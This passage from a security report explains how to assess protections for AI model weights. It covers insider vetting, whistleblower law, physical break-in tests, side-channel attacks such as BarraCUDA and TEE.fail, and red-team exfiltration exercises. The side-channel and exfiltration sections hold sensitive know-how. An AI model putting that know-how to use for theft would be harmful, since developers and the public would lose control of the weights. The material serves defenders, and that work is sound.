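The letter reflects the source's record, and the number how well the information fits with what independent sources report. They are separate because a trustworthy employee can repeat a false rumour, which might earn a B5, and a habitual liar can tell the truth. An F or a 6 means that the interviewer has no basis for a judgement, as with a first-time source, so neither is the worst grade.

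For an outside reader, the claim that two unrepaired flaws would have let OpenAI staff reach and copy the weights rates F3. The source gets an F because he is anonymous and has no public record of accuracy, though Harris and Harris, who know his identity, might justify a B or C. The information gets a 3 because it is technically plausible and the warnings made public in 2026 describe similar delays, but no independent source has confirmed the flaws.

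The Slack report and a matching repair record would raise the number to 2, and confirmation by someone who didn't rely on the same records could raise it to 1. The grade applies only to the period when he had access. Whether the flaws still exist is graded F6, because he told his interviewers he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them.

Graders tend to pair the letters and numbers, rating information from reliable sources as credible and information from unreliable sources as doubtful. An assessor can reduce this by having a colleague grade the information without knowing who supplied it.

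### How to assess the risk from insiders

An employee who knows about an unrepaired flaw can report it or exploit it. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national. According to NDTV, prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, and a court filing says he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The allegations concern executives' conversations and plans rather than weights, but if true, they show how much a legitimate account can reveal.

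Since 2012, US agencies that handle classified information have had to meet minimum standards for insider-threat programmes. Each programme needs a senior official in charge, trained analysts, monitoring of activity on classified networks, and staff training. Private AI developers can use CISA's self-assessment tool for insider risk. Like other audits, these checklists can show that safeguards exist but not that they work.

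A practical test is more informative. With approval from a few senior people, a trusted employee asks for access they don't need, copies a dummy weights file and tries to send it out. The assessor records who noticed, how long it took and whether the response would have stopped a real file from leaving. Past records are also useful, especially those showing how quickly the company closes departing employees' accounts and how many alerts it investigates.

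Vetting is harder to test, because nobody knows how many spies have passed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations while spying for Moscow. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency that used polygraphs on 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It calculated that, on optimistic assumptions about the test's accuracy, setting it to catch eight of the spies would also cause about 1,600 innocent people to fail. Any screening method has this problem when spies are rare, although a more accurate one produces fewer false alarms.

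Harris and Harris recommend much stricter vetting for a government-backed superintelligence project, including continuous monitoring, reviews of personal phones and laptops, and questions about family locations and travel. They also report complaints that the government's Top Secret clearance process is slow and ignores useful public data. Using more data would expose some lies but also turn up more harmless oddities that someone has to investigate.

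Monitoring can also discourage the security reports a company needs. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI went through all his digital records from his time there before dismissing him. A company has to investigate suspected leaks, but employees who expect a search after complaining about security may stop complaining. An assessor should find out who can open an investigation, who reviews that decision, and how often the people investigated had recently raised security concerns.

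### Pressure on Chinese nationals and the record of profiling

A senior researcher at a leading US lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. Several former defence and intelligence officers said that China's Ministry of State Security targets people for their Chinese ethnicity, including some US citizens, and exploits their family and financial ties to the mainland. They said the pressure usually begins with a relative's career or healthcare and can escalate to confiscation of property, imprisonment of relatives and intimidation in the US.

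Prosecutors have proved the use of some of these methods in American courts. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China, in which the organisers brought his elderly father from China to pressure him. The case shows that the Chinese state uses relatives as leverage, but not how often it does so to obtain AI secrets.

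The most vivid story in Harris and Harris is weaker evidence. A former national security executive said that when Berkeley lost power and internet access, Chinese students panicked because they had to check in with their handlers at set times. He got the story from a counterintelligence operation, which got it from a dormitory's resident assistant. The public report includes no document or student's account to support it, and nobody in the story worked at an AI lab.

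The US Justice Department has already tried a programme focused on China, the China Initiative, which it launched in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. Over time, it brought many cases against academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. In 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged in 77 cases. About 88% were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by then, although some cases were still open. A judge acquitted the engineer Anming Hu in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022.

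The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the decisions to prosecute, but that the initiative had fed a harmful perception of bias. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent and found that 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. The respondents were volunteers, so worried people may be overrepresented, but a developer that needs these researchers can't ignore the result.

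Profiling is also an inefficient way to find spies. Suppose a company employs 1,000 Chinese nationals, and China has recruited five of them. Investigating the whole group would mean examining 995 innocent people, and it would miss anyone of another nationality whom China had paid and everyone working for another state. If 100 employees can reach the weights, it makes more sense to vet all 100 equally thoroughly. The Star notes that federal and California law prevent OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality, so uniform vetting is also easier to defend legally.

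Harris and Harris acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, and that a project would face constitutional obstacles and a trade-off between security and talent. If their account of coercion is right, the company also needs a way for employees under pressure to ask for help, because someone who expects to lose their job for admitting that police have visited their parents will probably say nothing.

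### What protects people who speak

In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protection and said many of them feared retaliation, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The previous month, reporters had revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former staff could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms and released most former employees from them.

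US law limits such agreements. A company can't use one to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal trade secrets law also protects a person who discloses a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a developer can leave its weights vulnerable to theft without breaking any law, and these protections may not cover an employee who reports the vulnerability.

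California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes somewhat further. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed. The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers an unsecured way to access the weights may not qualify. A qualifying employee could report that the company had published false statements about how it protects its weights, since that would violate the act.

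In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel where people who work with providers of AI models can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the act, including contractors and former staff. The channel is useful for evidence about weights because the act requires providers of the most capable models to secure them. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report but may struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

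The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, is the proposal that best fits weight theft. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign state, steal advanced AI technology, even if the lapse broke no law. Employers couldn't make workers waive these rights by contract. The bill doesn't appear to have become law, so someone who finds such a lapse today has to work out which law, if any, covers them before deciding whom to tell.

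## Testing buildings and measuring signal leaks

An assessor can measure how long a stranger would take to get from the street to the server hall, and what signals an antenna in the car park could pick up from the machines inside, as far as the owner, the law and the available equipment allow. Few employees know either of these things, though they can describe the warnings a company ignored.

### From a walk-through to a mock attack

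A physical assessment usually begins with a walk-through. The assessor follows the routes that people, deliveries, cables and cooling air take into the building, checks the doors and cameras, and estimates how long each barrier would delay an intruder with suitable tools.

The timings matter because guards can stop only an intruder they reach in time. Suppose an intruder needs four minutes to get from the fence to the server hall, three to get through its door and five to finish the job inside, and the guards need six minutes to arrive. If a sensor at the fence raises the alarm, the intruder has 12 minutes of work left, so the guards arrive with six minutes to spare. If the only alarm sounds when the hall door opens, five minutes remain and the guards arrive a minute late. The guards must also defeat the intruder once they arrive. If they have a 90% chance of arriving in time and an 80% chance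 of winning once they do, they stop the attack 72% of the time.

In a tabletop exercise, attackers and defenders sit around a plan or model of the site and take turns explaining what they would do, while a referee tracks the time. The exercise costs little, and players can pretend to use explosives or shoot guards. But the players supply the timings and reactions themselves. If the security manager claims that guards would challenge anyone without a badge, the referee can't tell whether they would.

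In a covert entry test, testers try to get into the building without the ordinary guards knowing about the test, and they leave a harmless object or take a photograph to prove how far they got. A sticker on the target rack shows that an intruder could have touched the machine. Whether the intruder could then have obtained the weights depends on encryption, locked ports and how soon staff would notice an added device. Engineers have to test those separately, preferably on an identical server outside the live cluster.

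The most demanding stage is a full exercise with a mock attacking force. The guards know about it in advance, because an unannounced raid on armed guards could get someone killed. The exercise therefore tests whether they can win a fight they expect, but provides little evidence of how alert they are on an ordinary night.

### Gladstone's visit to a data center

The Harris brothers' November 2024 visit with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals was an authorized walk-through that included some of the reasoning of a tabletop exercise. Perrigo describes the special forces members as specialists in cyberespionage. The brothers also interviewed people responsible for security at other AI data centers that hyperscalers own and run, but this is the only visit they describe in any detail.

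One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the site. A footnote puts the budget for another operator's attack idea at under $30,000 and the facility's value at more than $2 billion. When the visitors asked the site's security lead how long recovery would take, he replied, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris combine these figures into their best-known physical finding, that $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for over six months.

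Nobody attacked the site or built the device, and the method is redacted in the published text. The finding is the judgement of experienced people on a tour. The estimate of recovery time is more persuasive than the estimate of attack cost, because the person who gave it was responsible for the site and had no obvious reason to make it look fragile. It is also consistent with the long waiting lists for large electrical equipment. The attack cost is harder to assess because the operator added that it was for an attacker who had all the necessary parts, and an outsider can't tell whether it includes reconnaissance, trained people or failed attempts. Comparing that cost with the value of the whole building also exaggerates the damage somewhat, since the owner would lose one component and months of use but keep the chips.

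The estimate concerns a denial attack and provides no evidence about whether the same operators could have copied the weights, although press coverage of the report conflated the two dangers. A site can be easy to disable but hard to steal from, for example if its electrical transformers are behind a thin fence and its servers are behind several guarded doors.

Harris and Harris found security very uneven at the data centers they visited. Taking photographs in the server halls was often difficult, while something else, which they redact, was easy. They attribute this partly to the fact that a data center's security rules usually come from contracts with the customers who use the building, so a customer who never asked about the roof may have no protection there.

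An operator also told them that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the strike. If the owner has since installed them, the $20,000 figure is out of date for that site, and only another visit could establish the current cost. Perrigo adds that the brothers learned of an attempted attack on a component of a different AI data center, which would have shut the center down for months if it had succeeded. A documented attempt would be stronger evidence of the danger than an estimate, but the brothers named neither the site nor the attacker.

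Harris and Harris recommend that, from the design stage, people who have carried out such operations take part in both tabletop exercises and live tests. They suggest starting with a prototype as small as a single accelerator, or eight with a simulated network, which testers can attack and engineers can rebuild before construction begins. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in racks, locks and shielding, though it can't test guards or fences. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that without such work, dozens of sites could prove impossible to retrofit.

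### How US nuclear plants test their guards

Full exercises with a mock attacking force have been routine in the nuclear industry for decades. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) dates the US programme to 1991. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the exercises force-on-force inspections, and federal law requires them at least once every three years.

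Each site has to defend against a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. Reactors must withstand sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also prevent the theft of nuclear material, which makes them the closer parallel to a building that stores model weights.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked the site, counted the defenders and studied their positions. They then ran tabletop drills on a mock-up of the plant, including the role of police. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they used the results to write attack scenarios aimed at the site's likely weak points. A mock adversary force then carried out those attacks with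 simulated weapons and explosives. The plant kept its normal guards on duty throughout and used a second team for the exercise, so that a real attacker couldn't take advantage of the exercise.

The 18 inspections in 2025 produced these results.

| Outcome | What it means | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their approved strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers reached some of the equipment they needed to destroy, but not all of it | 1 |
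| Ineffective | The guards failed to show that their strategy worked | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise itself | 0 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather, or a lapse in government funding | 3 |

The NRC publishes exercise totals but keeps the details of each failure secret. The totals for 2018 to 2025 include eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year. AI developers could report their own tests the same way, so that outsiders can see that a test took place and how often the defence failed, without revealing specific weaknesses to attackers.

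A good record across the industry is still weak evidence about any one plant. If mock attackers would beat a plant's guards one time in ten, the plant would pass a single exercise 90% of the time and two in a row 81% of the time, and then wait up to three years for the next inspection. The exercises are useful mainly for exposing specific mistakes that the plant can fix.

### Criticisms of the nuclear exercises

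Nuclear plants get a lot of warning before inspections. In 2004 NRC staff recommended 8 to 12 weeks' notice because longer notice might give a less accurate picture of the guards' usual readiness. The commissioners later extended it to 24 months (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2016). Guards with two years to prepare for an inspection will probably perform better than they would in an ordinary month.

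The rules also limit what the mock attackers can do. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that staff would evaluate an industry-developed scoring system that caps how many of the design basis threat's features one scenario may combine. The stated aim is to keep scenarios reasonable for a private security force to defend against. Staff also planned to stop live tests of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, including entry through narrow unguarded openings in the security boundary, and to examine those routes in other inspections. King accepted that people might conclude the exercises no longer covered the whole threat.

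The most disputed change gives plants more control over the tests. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision on 2 April 2026 to let plants take a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC will stop conducting exercises and instead observe one that the plant runs itself. The commissioners also kept NRC exercises at one per inspection. King had asked for two, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack.

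Edwin Lyman, a physicist who follows nuclear security, called the new arrangement "a stage-managed event—akin to a professional wrestling match" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He argues that exercises run entirely by plant managers and staff create a conflict of interest that Congress told the NRC to avoid.

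King had recommended giving plants the larger role in writing scenarios, but not letting them run the exercises. He compared this role with the one plants already have in the NRC's emergency preparedness exercises, where they write the scenarios and are expected to identify their own deficiencies. Under his proposal, the NRC would still choose the targets and lines of attack, and would have to approve each scenario. He still listed doubts about independence among the drawbacks, and those doubts are stronger for an exercise that the plant runs itself.

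King also wanted to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. He wrote that the labels had encouraged a win-or-lose mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that time-outs and simulations can distort a result. His complaint about scoring is fair, and the commissioners agreed to change how the NRC describes outcomes.

An AI developer that wanted similar exercises would first need someone to write its design basis threat. The nuclear version would be a poor model for a company worried about OC5, because it limits scenarios to attacks that private guards can be expected to defeat. The exercises would also need a different measure of success. Guards can still stop a uranium thief at the gate, but an intruder in a server hall may need only to attach a small device and leave. An exercise about weights should therefore count an unnoticed visit as a defeat for the guards, even if the intruder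 takes nothing.

Strong guards also leave other routes open. According to the NRC, 41 of the 61 security findings at the power plants in 2025 were about computer security, and five came from force-on-force inspections.

### Who can authorise a break-in

Permission is the only legal difference between covertly entering a building to test its security and burgling it. On 11 September 2019, shortly after midnight, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. They worked for Coalfire, a security company that the state's court administration had hired to test its buildings and computers.

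De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the state had authorised physical tests at five locations and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The pair waited for the police, and six officers checked their papers and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and had them jailed. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), he insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work.

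Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, and a court set bail at $100,000. KrebsOnSecurity reported that prosecutors dropped the last charges on 30 January 2020. Almost six years later, the testers settled a lawsuit against the county and the sheriff for $600,000 (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but it ended the case without a court ruling on that question.

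The sheriff's objection had some basis. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm investigating for the courts found the contract ambiguous about entry after business hours. The firm also found that the state courts, which had given permission for the test, probably controlled security in their own areas of a county building, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but that their authority over the rest was unclear.

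Many AI clusters are also in buildings that their developers don't fully control. A developer may rent a hall from a cloud company, which may lease the building from a third firm, while a contractor supplies the guards. The developer can let testers try to break into its own locked cage, but it can't authorize them to pick the lock on the landlord's back door or walk past another customer's servers. The assessor therefore needs written consent from everyone who controls part of the route, specifying the permitted hours, rooms and methods. Testers also need the number of someone who can be reached at night and is senior enough to vouch for them, and local police commanders may need to know about the test.

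Each person who learns of the test makes it less realistic, so the usual compromise is to tell a few senior people but not the guards on shift. Iowa's supreme court went further and banned physical break-ins at courthouses and any testing visits outside normal hours, according to the Associated Press. It also required a lawyer to review every contract. Legal review should prevent a repeat of the dispute, but the ban stops anyone from finding out whether a courthouse is secure at night. De Mercurio and Wynn say they got into every building they tested, often by trivial means, and found the door in Adel unlocked.

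Even a successful test can leave the parties disagreeing about what happened. The Associated Press reported that the two men had entered the state's judicial building undetected. The testers say that a state trooper met them there, checked their authorisation and let them continue. If they are right, they got into the building but security noticed them, which is a much better result for the defenders. At a data center, a time-stamped log that both sides sign would settle such questions.

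### How equipment leaks information

Someone who can't get into the hall may still learn something from outside through side channels, because the equipment's power use, radio waves and faint sounds depend partly on the data it is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's codename for studying these signals and how to block them.

Governments have known about signal leaks since the Second World War. According to a declassified NSA history, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories noticed that a US military cipher machine produced a spike on an oscilloscope across the room each time it encrypted a letter. To persuade the sceptical army, Bell's engineers recorded signals for an hour from a building about 80 feet away from a code centre in New York, and within hours they had recovered about three quarters of the text. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that inexpensive equipment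 could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from hundreds of metres away, using the screen's radio emissions.

In a covert channel, unlike a side channel, malicious software on the machine makes it transmit data on purpose. In 2024 Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University showed that such software could make a computer's memory emit radio signals carrying up to about 1,000 bits per second over a few metres. A covert channel may carry data from a machine with no network connection, but the attacker first has to get the software onto it.

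### What laboratories have recovered

Peter Horvath, Yuval Yarom and colleagues first released BarraCUDA, the best-known extraction of weights this way, in 2023. They worked on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with a graphics processor that companies build into robots and cameras. They had physical possession of the board and held a probe close to the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions while it ran an image-recognition network.

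The researchers recovered the weights of real networks by testing guesses. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how strongly the chip should radiate as it multiplies that value by a known input, then compares the predictions with recordings made for many different inputs. The correct value matches the recordings best, and the attacker moves on to the next weight. The result was important because it showed that graphics processors leak weights. However, the networks were tiny by frontier standards, and the researchers could place the probe wherever they liked. At 16 bits each, a terabyte holds 500 billion weights. At one second per weight, a single probe would need almost 16,000 years to recover them all.

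A model's structure is a much smaller target than its weights. In 2024 a team at North Carolina State University used the emissions of a Google Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, to work out a network's layers and settings with more than 99% accuracy. Their method, TPUXtract, did not recover the weights. Harris and Harris write that they saw a live demonstration of a similar attack, which reconstructed a small AI model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption alone. The TPUXtract result makes their account believable.

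The most relevant recent work is on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. This relies on attestation, where the processor uses a secret key to sign a statement that it is genuine and is protecting the data. A developer that rents machines can require this proof before sending its weights to them.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors. They spent less than $1,000 on parts to build a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text every time, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out secret signing keys. With a stolen key, they could pass off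 an unprotected machine as a protected one, and they showed that this also undermined the confidential computing feature of Nvidia's AI accelerators.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and administrator-level control of its software, unlike attacks that pick up signals from a distance. For model weights, it matters most where someone other than the developer runs the machines, such as a cloud company's technician. An intruder could also fit the tapping device during a short visit, or a supplier could do so before delivery. Intel and AMD responded that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. Even when a cluster is said to use confidential computing, an assessor should therefore ask who can open the servers and how often anyone inspects them.

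| Work | Device | Access | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, 2023 | Nvidia Jetson board | Probe close to the chip | Weights of small image-recognition networks |
| TPUXtract, 2024 | Google Edge TPU | Probe close to the chip | Layers and settings, no weights |
| Demonstration to Harris and Harris, by 2025 | Unnamed hardware | Power measurements | Architecture of a small model |
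| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers | Device fitted inside the server, plus control of its software | Signing keys |

None of these teams recovered the weights of a large model from a working cluster. In a real data hall, thousands of accelerators run at once and drown out each other's signals, and walls and distance weaken any signals that get outside.

### How long a leak would take

Frontier weights are so large that the speed of a leak matters as much as its existence. Guri's radio channel sends at most roughly 1,000 bits per second. At that speed, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 254 years to send, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

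| Speed of the leak | One terabyte of weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 254,000 years | About 4 minutes |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 254 years | About a quarter of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | Less than a thousandth of a second |

Keys are therefore the more likely target. But the attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen disk or a poorly guarded backup. Such a copy may be easier to get than the running model, because developers often treat encrypted copies as safe to move and store. An assessor should check where these copies are kept as well as how well the key is shielded. Keeping the key in a separate, well-shielded device and changing it regularly costs far less than shielding an entire hall.

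An attacker could shorten the time needed to steal the weights. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 usually leaves a model working reasonably well, and would cut 254 years to about 63. A thousand receivers, each capturing different data at one kilobit per second, would collect the full terabyte in about 93 days. Placing that many receivers near the right chips without anyone noticing would be extremely difficult, so low bandwidth is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't make the theft impossible.

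### Gladstone's claim about direct extraction

Harris and Harris write that TEMPEST techniques may be far more advanced than most people recognise, and that some hostile states could plausibly have side-channel attacks that allow "direct weight exfiltration under certain conditions". Other people who accept that side channels are a threat usually think they could reveal keys but not whole models. The sentences that appear to support Harris and Harris's claim are redacted, and the only evidence they felt able to share is the demonstration on a small model.

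That demonstration gives the claim only limited support. A description of a small network's architecture fits in a few lines of text, while the weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte or more. To copy one terabyte within a year, an attacker would have to receive about 254 kilobits of usable data every second. The phrase "under certain conditions" also omits the details an engineer would most want, such as how close the receiver has to be and how large the model was.

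The claim does have some basis, though. Van Eck's screens leaked far more than a kilobit per second, partly because a screen redraws the same picture many times a second and a receiver can average out the noise. A finished model serving users also reads the same weights from memory over and over. In principle, an eavesdropper could exploit that repetition too, which would make sites that run finished models more exposed than sites that train new ones, where the weights keep changing. But the eavesdropper would have to separate one stream of data from thousands of others moving at very high speed, and no published experiment has come close to doing that in a data center.

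On the public evidence, theft of keys by side channel is a realistic danger. Some people claim that a frontier model can also be extracted directly this way, which is unproven, though they may have seen better evidence than the public has. This was one of the subjects on which RAND's experts disagreed most. A government could narrow the dispute without publishing the method by having a security-cleared laboratory try it on a large model in a working data hall, then announcing only how far away the laboratory was and how much of the model it recovered.

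### Measuring leaks at a working site

To measure leaks, an assessor has the machines run a known, repeating pattern of work and looks for the same pattern outside the hall. Antennas at the walls and the fence pick up radio emissions, while sensors on power lines, pipes and ducts pick up signals that metal carries out of the building. If the pattern appears at the fence, the assessor has to work out whether the leaked signal contains anything useful, since one that reveals only when the machines are busy is of little help to a thief.

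The result of a signal-leak test depends on how far away the assessor assumes the attacker will be. NATO's equipment standard has three levels, for eavesdroppers roughly one, 20 and 100 metres away. The signal limits are classified, so a private assessor can measure emissions but can't check them against those limits. Harris and Harris conclude that only the intelligence and national security agencies, with experts from industry, can estimate the real threat.

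Some defences don't require classified knowledge. Harris and Harris list shielding, controlled zones around the equipment, fibre-optic cable in place of copper, and a minimum distance between sensitive machines and ventilation ducts. They warn that the builder has to include many of these in the original design. An assessor can check whether a site has them in a one-day walk-through, but also has to measure signal leaks from the finished room, because a shielded room can still leak badly around a damaged door seal. Fibre gives off no useful radio signal, but former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that states have non-public methods to which even private fibre links between data centers are highly vulnerable.

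Distance is the simplest protection, because signals weaken as they spread and a stranger with an antenna is easier to spot in an empty field than on a city street. Harris and Harris therefore recommend new sites far from towns, where staff would also be harder to overhear with long-range microphones. They acknowledge that some researchers may refuse to move there.

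## Testing networks by simulated attack

An attacker with a working login doesn't need to enter the building or listen for its radio signals. A company can have a red team attack its networks to find out how far such an attacker could get.

### How an exercise aimed at the weights works

The red team begins with threat intelligence, which is information about who is likely to attack the company and how they have attacked others. An analyst might find that a particular state's hackers usually start by phishing software engineers (sending messages that trick them into giving up a password or running a malicious program). The team then plans its attack around those habits. Without this step, the company learns only how well it resists the testers' preferred methods, which may differ from those of the state it fears.

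Next, the company chooses what the red team will try to steal. It won't want even the red team to remove the real weights, so it can fill a marker file with random numbers and store it exactly like the weights, with the same encryption, permissions and monitoring. If the red team gets the marker out, a thief could probably have taken the weights by the same route.

The marker should be as large as the weights. Otherwise the testers have to measure their transfer speed and calculate how long the weights would take to send. A connection that sends a one-gigabyte marker in 80 seconds would need 22 hours to send a terabyte of weights. The marker should also trigger the same alarms as the weights and no others. RAND describes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alert if anyone opens it, and adds that many experts consider them ineffective. A marker with that kind of alarm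 would make the company's detection look better than it is.

The rules of engagement state which systems the testers may attack, which methods they may not use, and what they must do if they find customers' data. Any cloud company or supplier that owns part of the attack route has to agree to the test, just as a landlord has to agree to a physical break-in test. A small control group inside the company knows about the exercise and can stop it. If the defenders raise an alarm, this group can tell them whether they have found the testers or a real intruder.

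During the attack, the red team logs the time of each action. Comparing this log with the defenders' records shows when the first alert appeared, when somebody read it and when the defenders cut the intruder off. If the testers send out a one-terabyte marker file at 100 megabits per second and the defenders break the connection after six hours, about 270 gigabytes, or 27% of the file, will already have left the network. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate components.

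Afterwards, the testers and the company go through the logs together, the company makes repairs, and the testers try the same route again. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Harris and Harris said that one flaw stayed open for months after red teamers had found it, a delay that a retest with a fixed date would have exposed. Companies may be tempted to skip the retest because it costs money and everyone already knows what went wrong.

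### What the testers start with

The result depends heavily on how much access the company gives the testers at the beginning.

| Starting point | What the exercise tests | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public information only | Whether a stranger can get in, and whether anyone notices | Weaknesses deeper inside, if the outer defences use up the testers' time |
| An employee's account | What a spy, a bribed employee or someone with a stolen password could reach | Weaknesses in the outer defences |
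| Design documents and source code | Flaws that a patient attacker could eventually find | Whether staff would notice an attacker studying the system |
| Control of a machine that holds the weights | Whether the files can leave | How an attacker would reach that machine |

Starting a simulated attack from outside the company's network is the most realistic option, but it can waste much of the exercise. A state could spend years getting past the login page, but testers who spend 10 of their 12 weeks on that step will learn little about how well the company protects its weights.

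It is fair to give testers an account or the source code. RAND advises companies aiming for SL3 to assume that an attacker is an insider, has zero-days, or has spent more time studying the system than its developers have. Testers who can read the design save months of reconnaissance. They can also change starting points during the exercise, for example by starting outside and receiving an employee's account if they haven't got in after four weeks.

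### RAND's testing requirements by level

Each of RAND's security levels keeps the testing requirements of those below it.

| Level | Testing that RAND adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own security staff look for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and tries to break in before the company treats it as secure |
| SL3 | Continuing penetration tests, including of buildings, and a well-funded elite outside team that also plays insiders |
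| SL4 | Outside testers with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services; automated and manual attempts to get weights out |
| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists who search for new zero-days that could affect the system |

At SL3, RAND wants outside testers who have found and exploited serious flaws before and who know how state-backed groups work. The company would give them its design and code, employee credentials, and any other access that would let them test something new. The testers would pay particular attention to the software through which staff use the weights and the system that verifies staff identities.

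RAND also requires independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they break one, the whole system fails the test. A company could fail even if the testers never got near the weights, but it can't safely rely on the remaining layers, since a state with several zero-days might defeat them.

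The attempts to remove weights at SL4 assume that the attacker is already inside. In the automated version, the company places software alongside the weights, and this software continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, so staff should find out quickly if someone opens a connection by mistake. In the manual version, specialists start at the server that holds the weights and look for any way out. RAND suggests that hardware at this level should limit outgoing data to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, so the specialists would look for a way around that limit.

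RAND adds only the search for zero-days at SL5. No company could hire a red team that matched an OC5 operation.

### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have organised exercises of this kind for more than a decade. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 for firms that matter to the stability of the UK's financial system. One company studies who might attack the firm and how, and testers then use that research to attack the firm's live systems. Regulators monitor the exercise and how the firm fixes the weaknesses it reveals.

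The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms selected by regulators to undergo a threat-led test, normally at least once every three years. The simulated attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers and defenders then replay it together. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a login that a real attacker would probably have obtained with more time.

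AI developers could copy most of this. The most valuable part is the regulator's involvement, because a company that arranges its own test can choose an easy scope and keep a bad result to itself. No AI regulator appears to run a comparable scheme.

Threat intelligence would be harder to copy. Analysts can study many recorded attacks on banks, but they have little public evidence of how states try to steal model weights, so they would depend more on what governments chose to share. Bank exercises concentrate on services such as payments, which a bank can restore after an attack. Because a developer can't undo a theft of weights, its exercise should focus more on how quickly the defenders react.

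### CISA's attack on an infrastructure operator

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) is one of the fullest public accounts of a red-team exercise. The agency's red team spent about three months attacking an American critical infrastructure operator that had asked for the test. CISA released the account in coordination with the operator, which it did not name.

The team started with public information. It sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people, one of whom ran two malicious programs. A technical control unknown to the team stopped the programs from giving the team access. The operator's endpoint protection, software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity, raised an alert, but nobody read it.

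The testers then found outdated software on a web server open to the internet. Someone who had tested the server earlier, under a programme that invites outsiders to report flaws, had apparently left a hidden program on it that accepted remote commands. The operator's security staff had already warned managers about the outdated software, and the managers had accepted the risk. The operator later added a firewall to protect the server, but set it only to monitor attacks, not block them.

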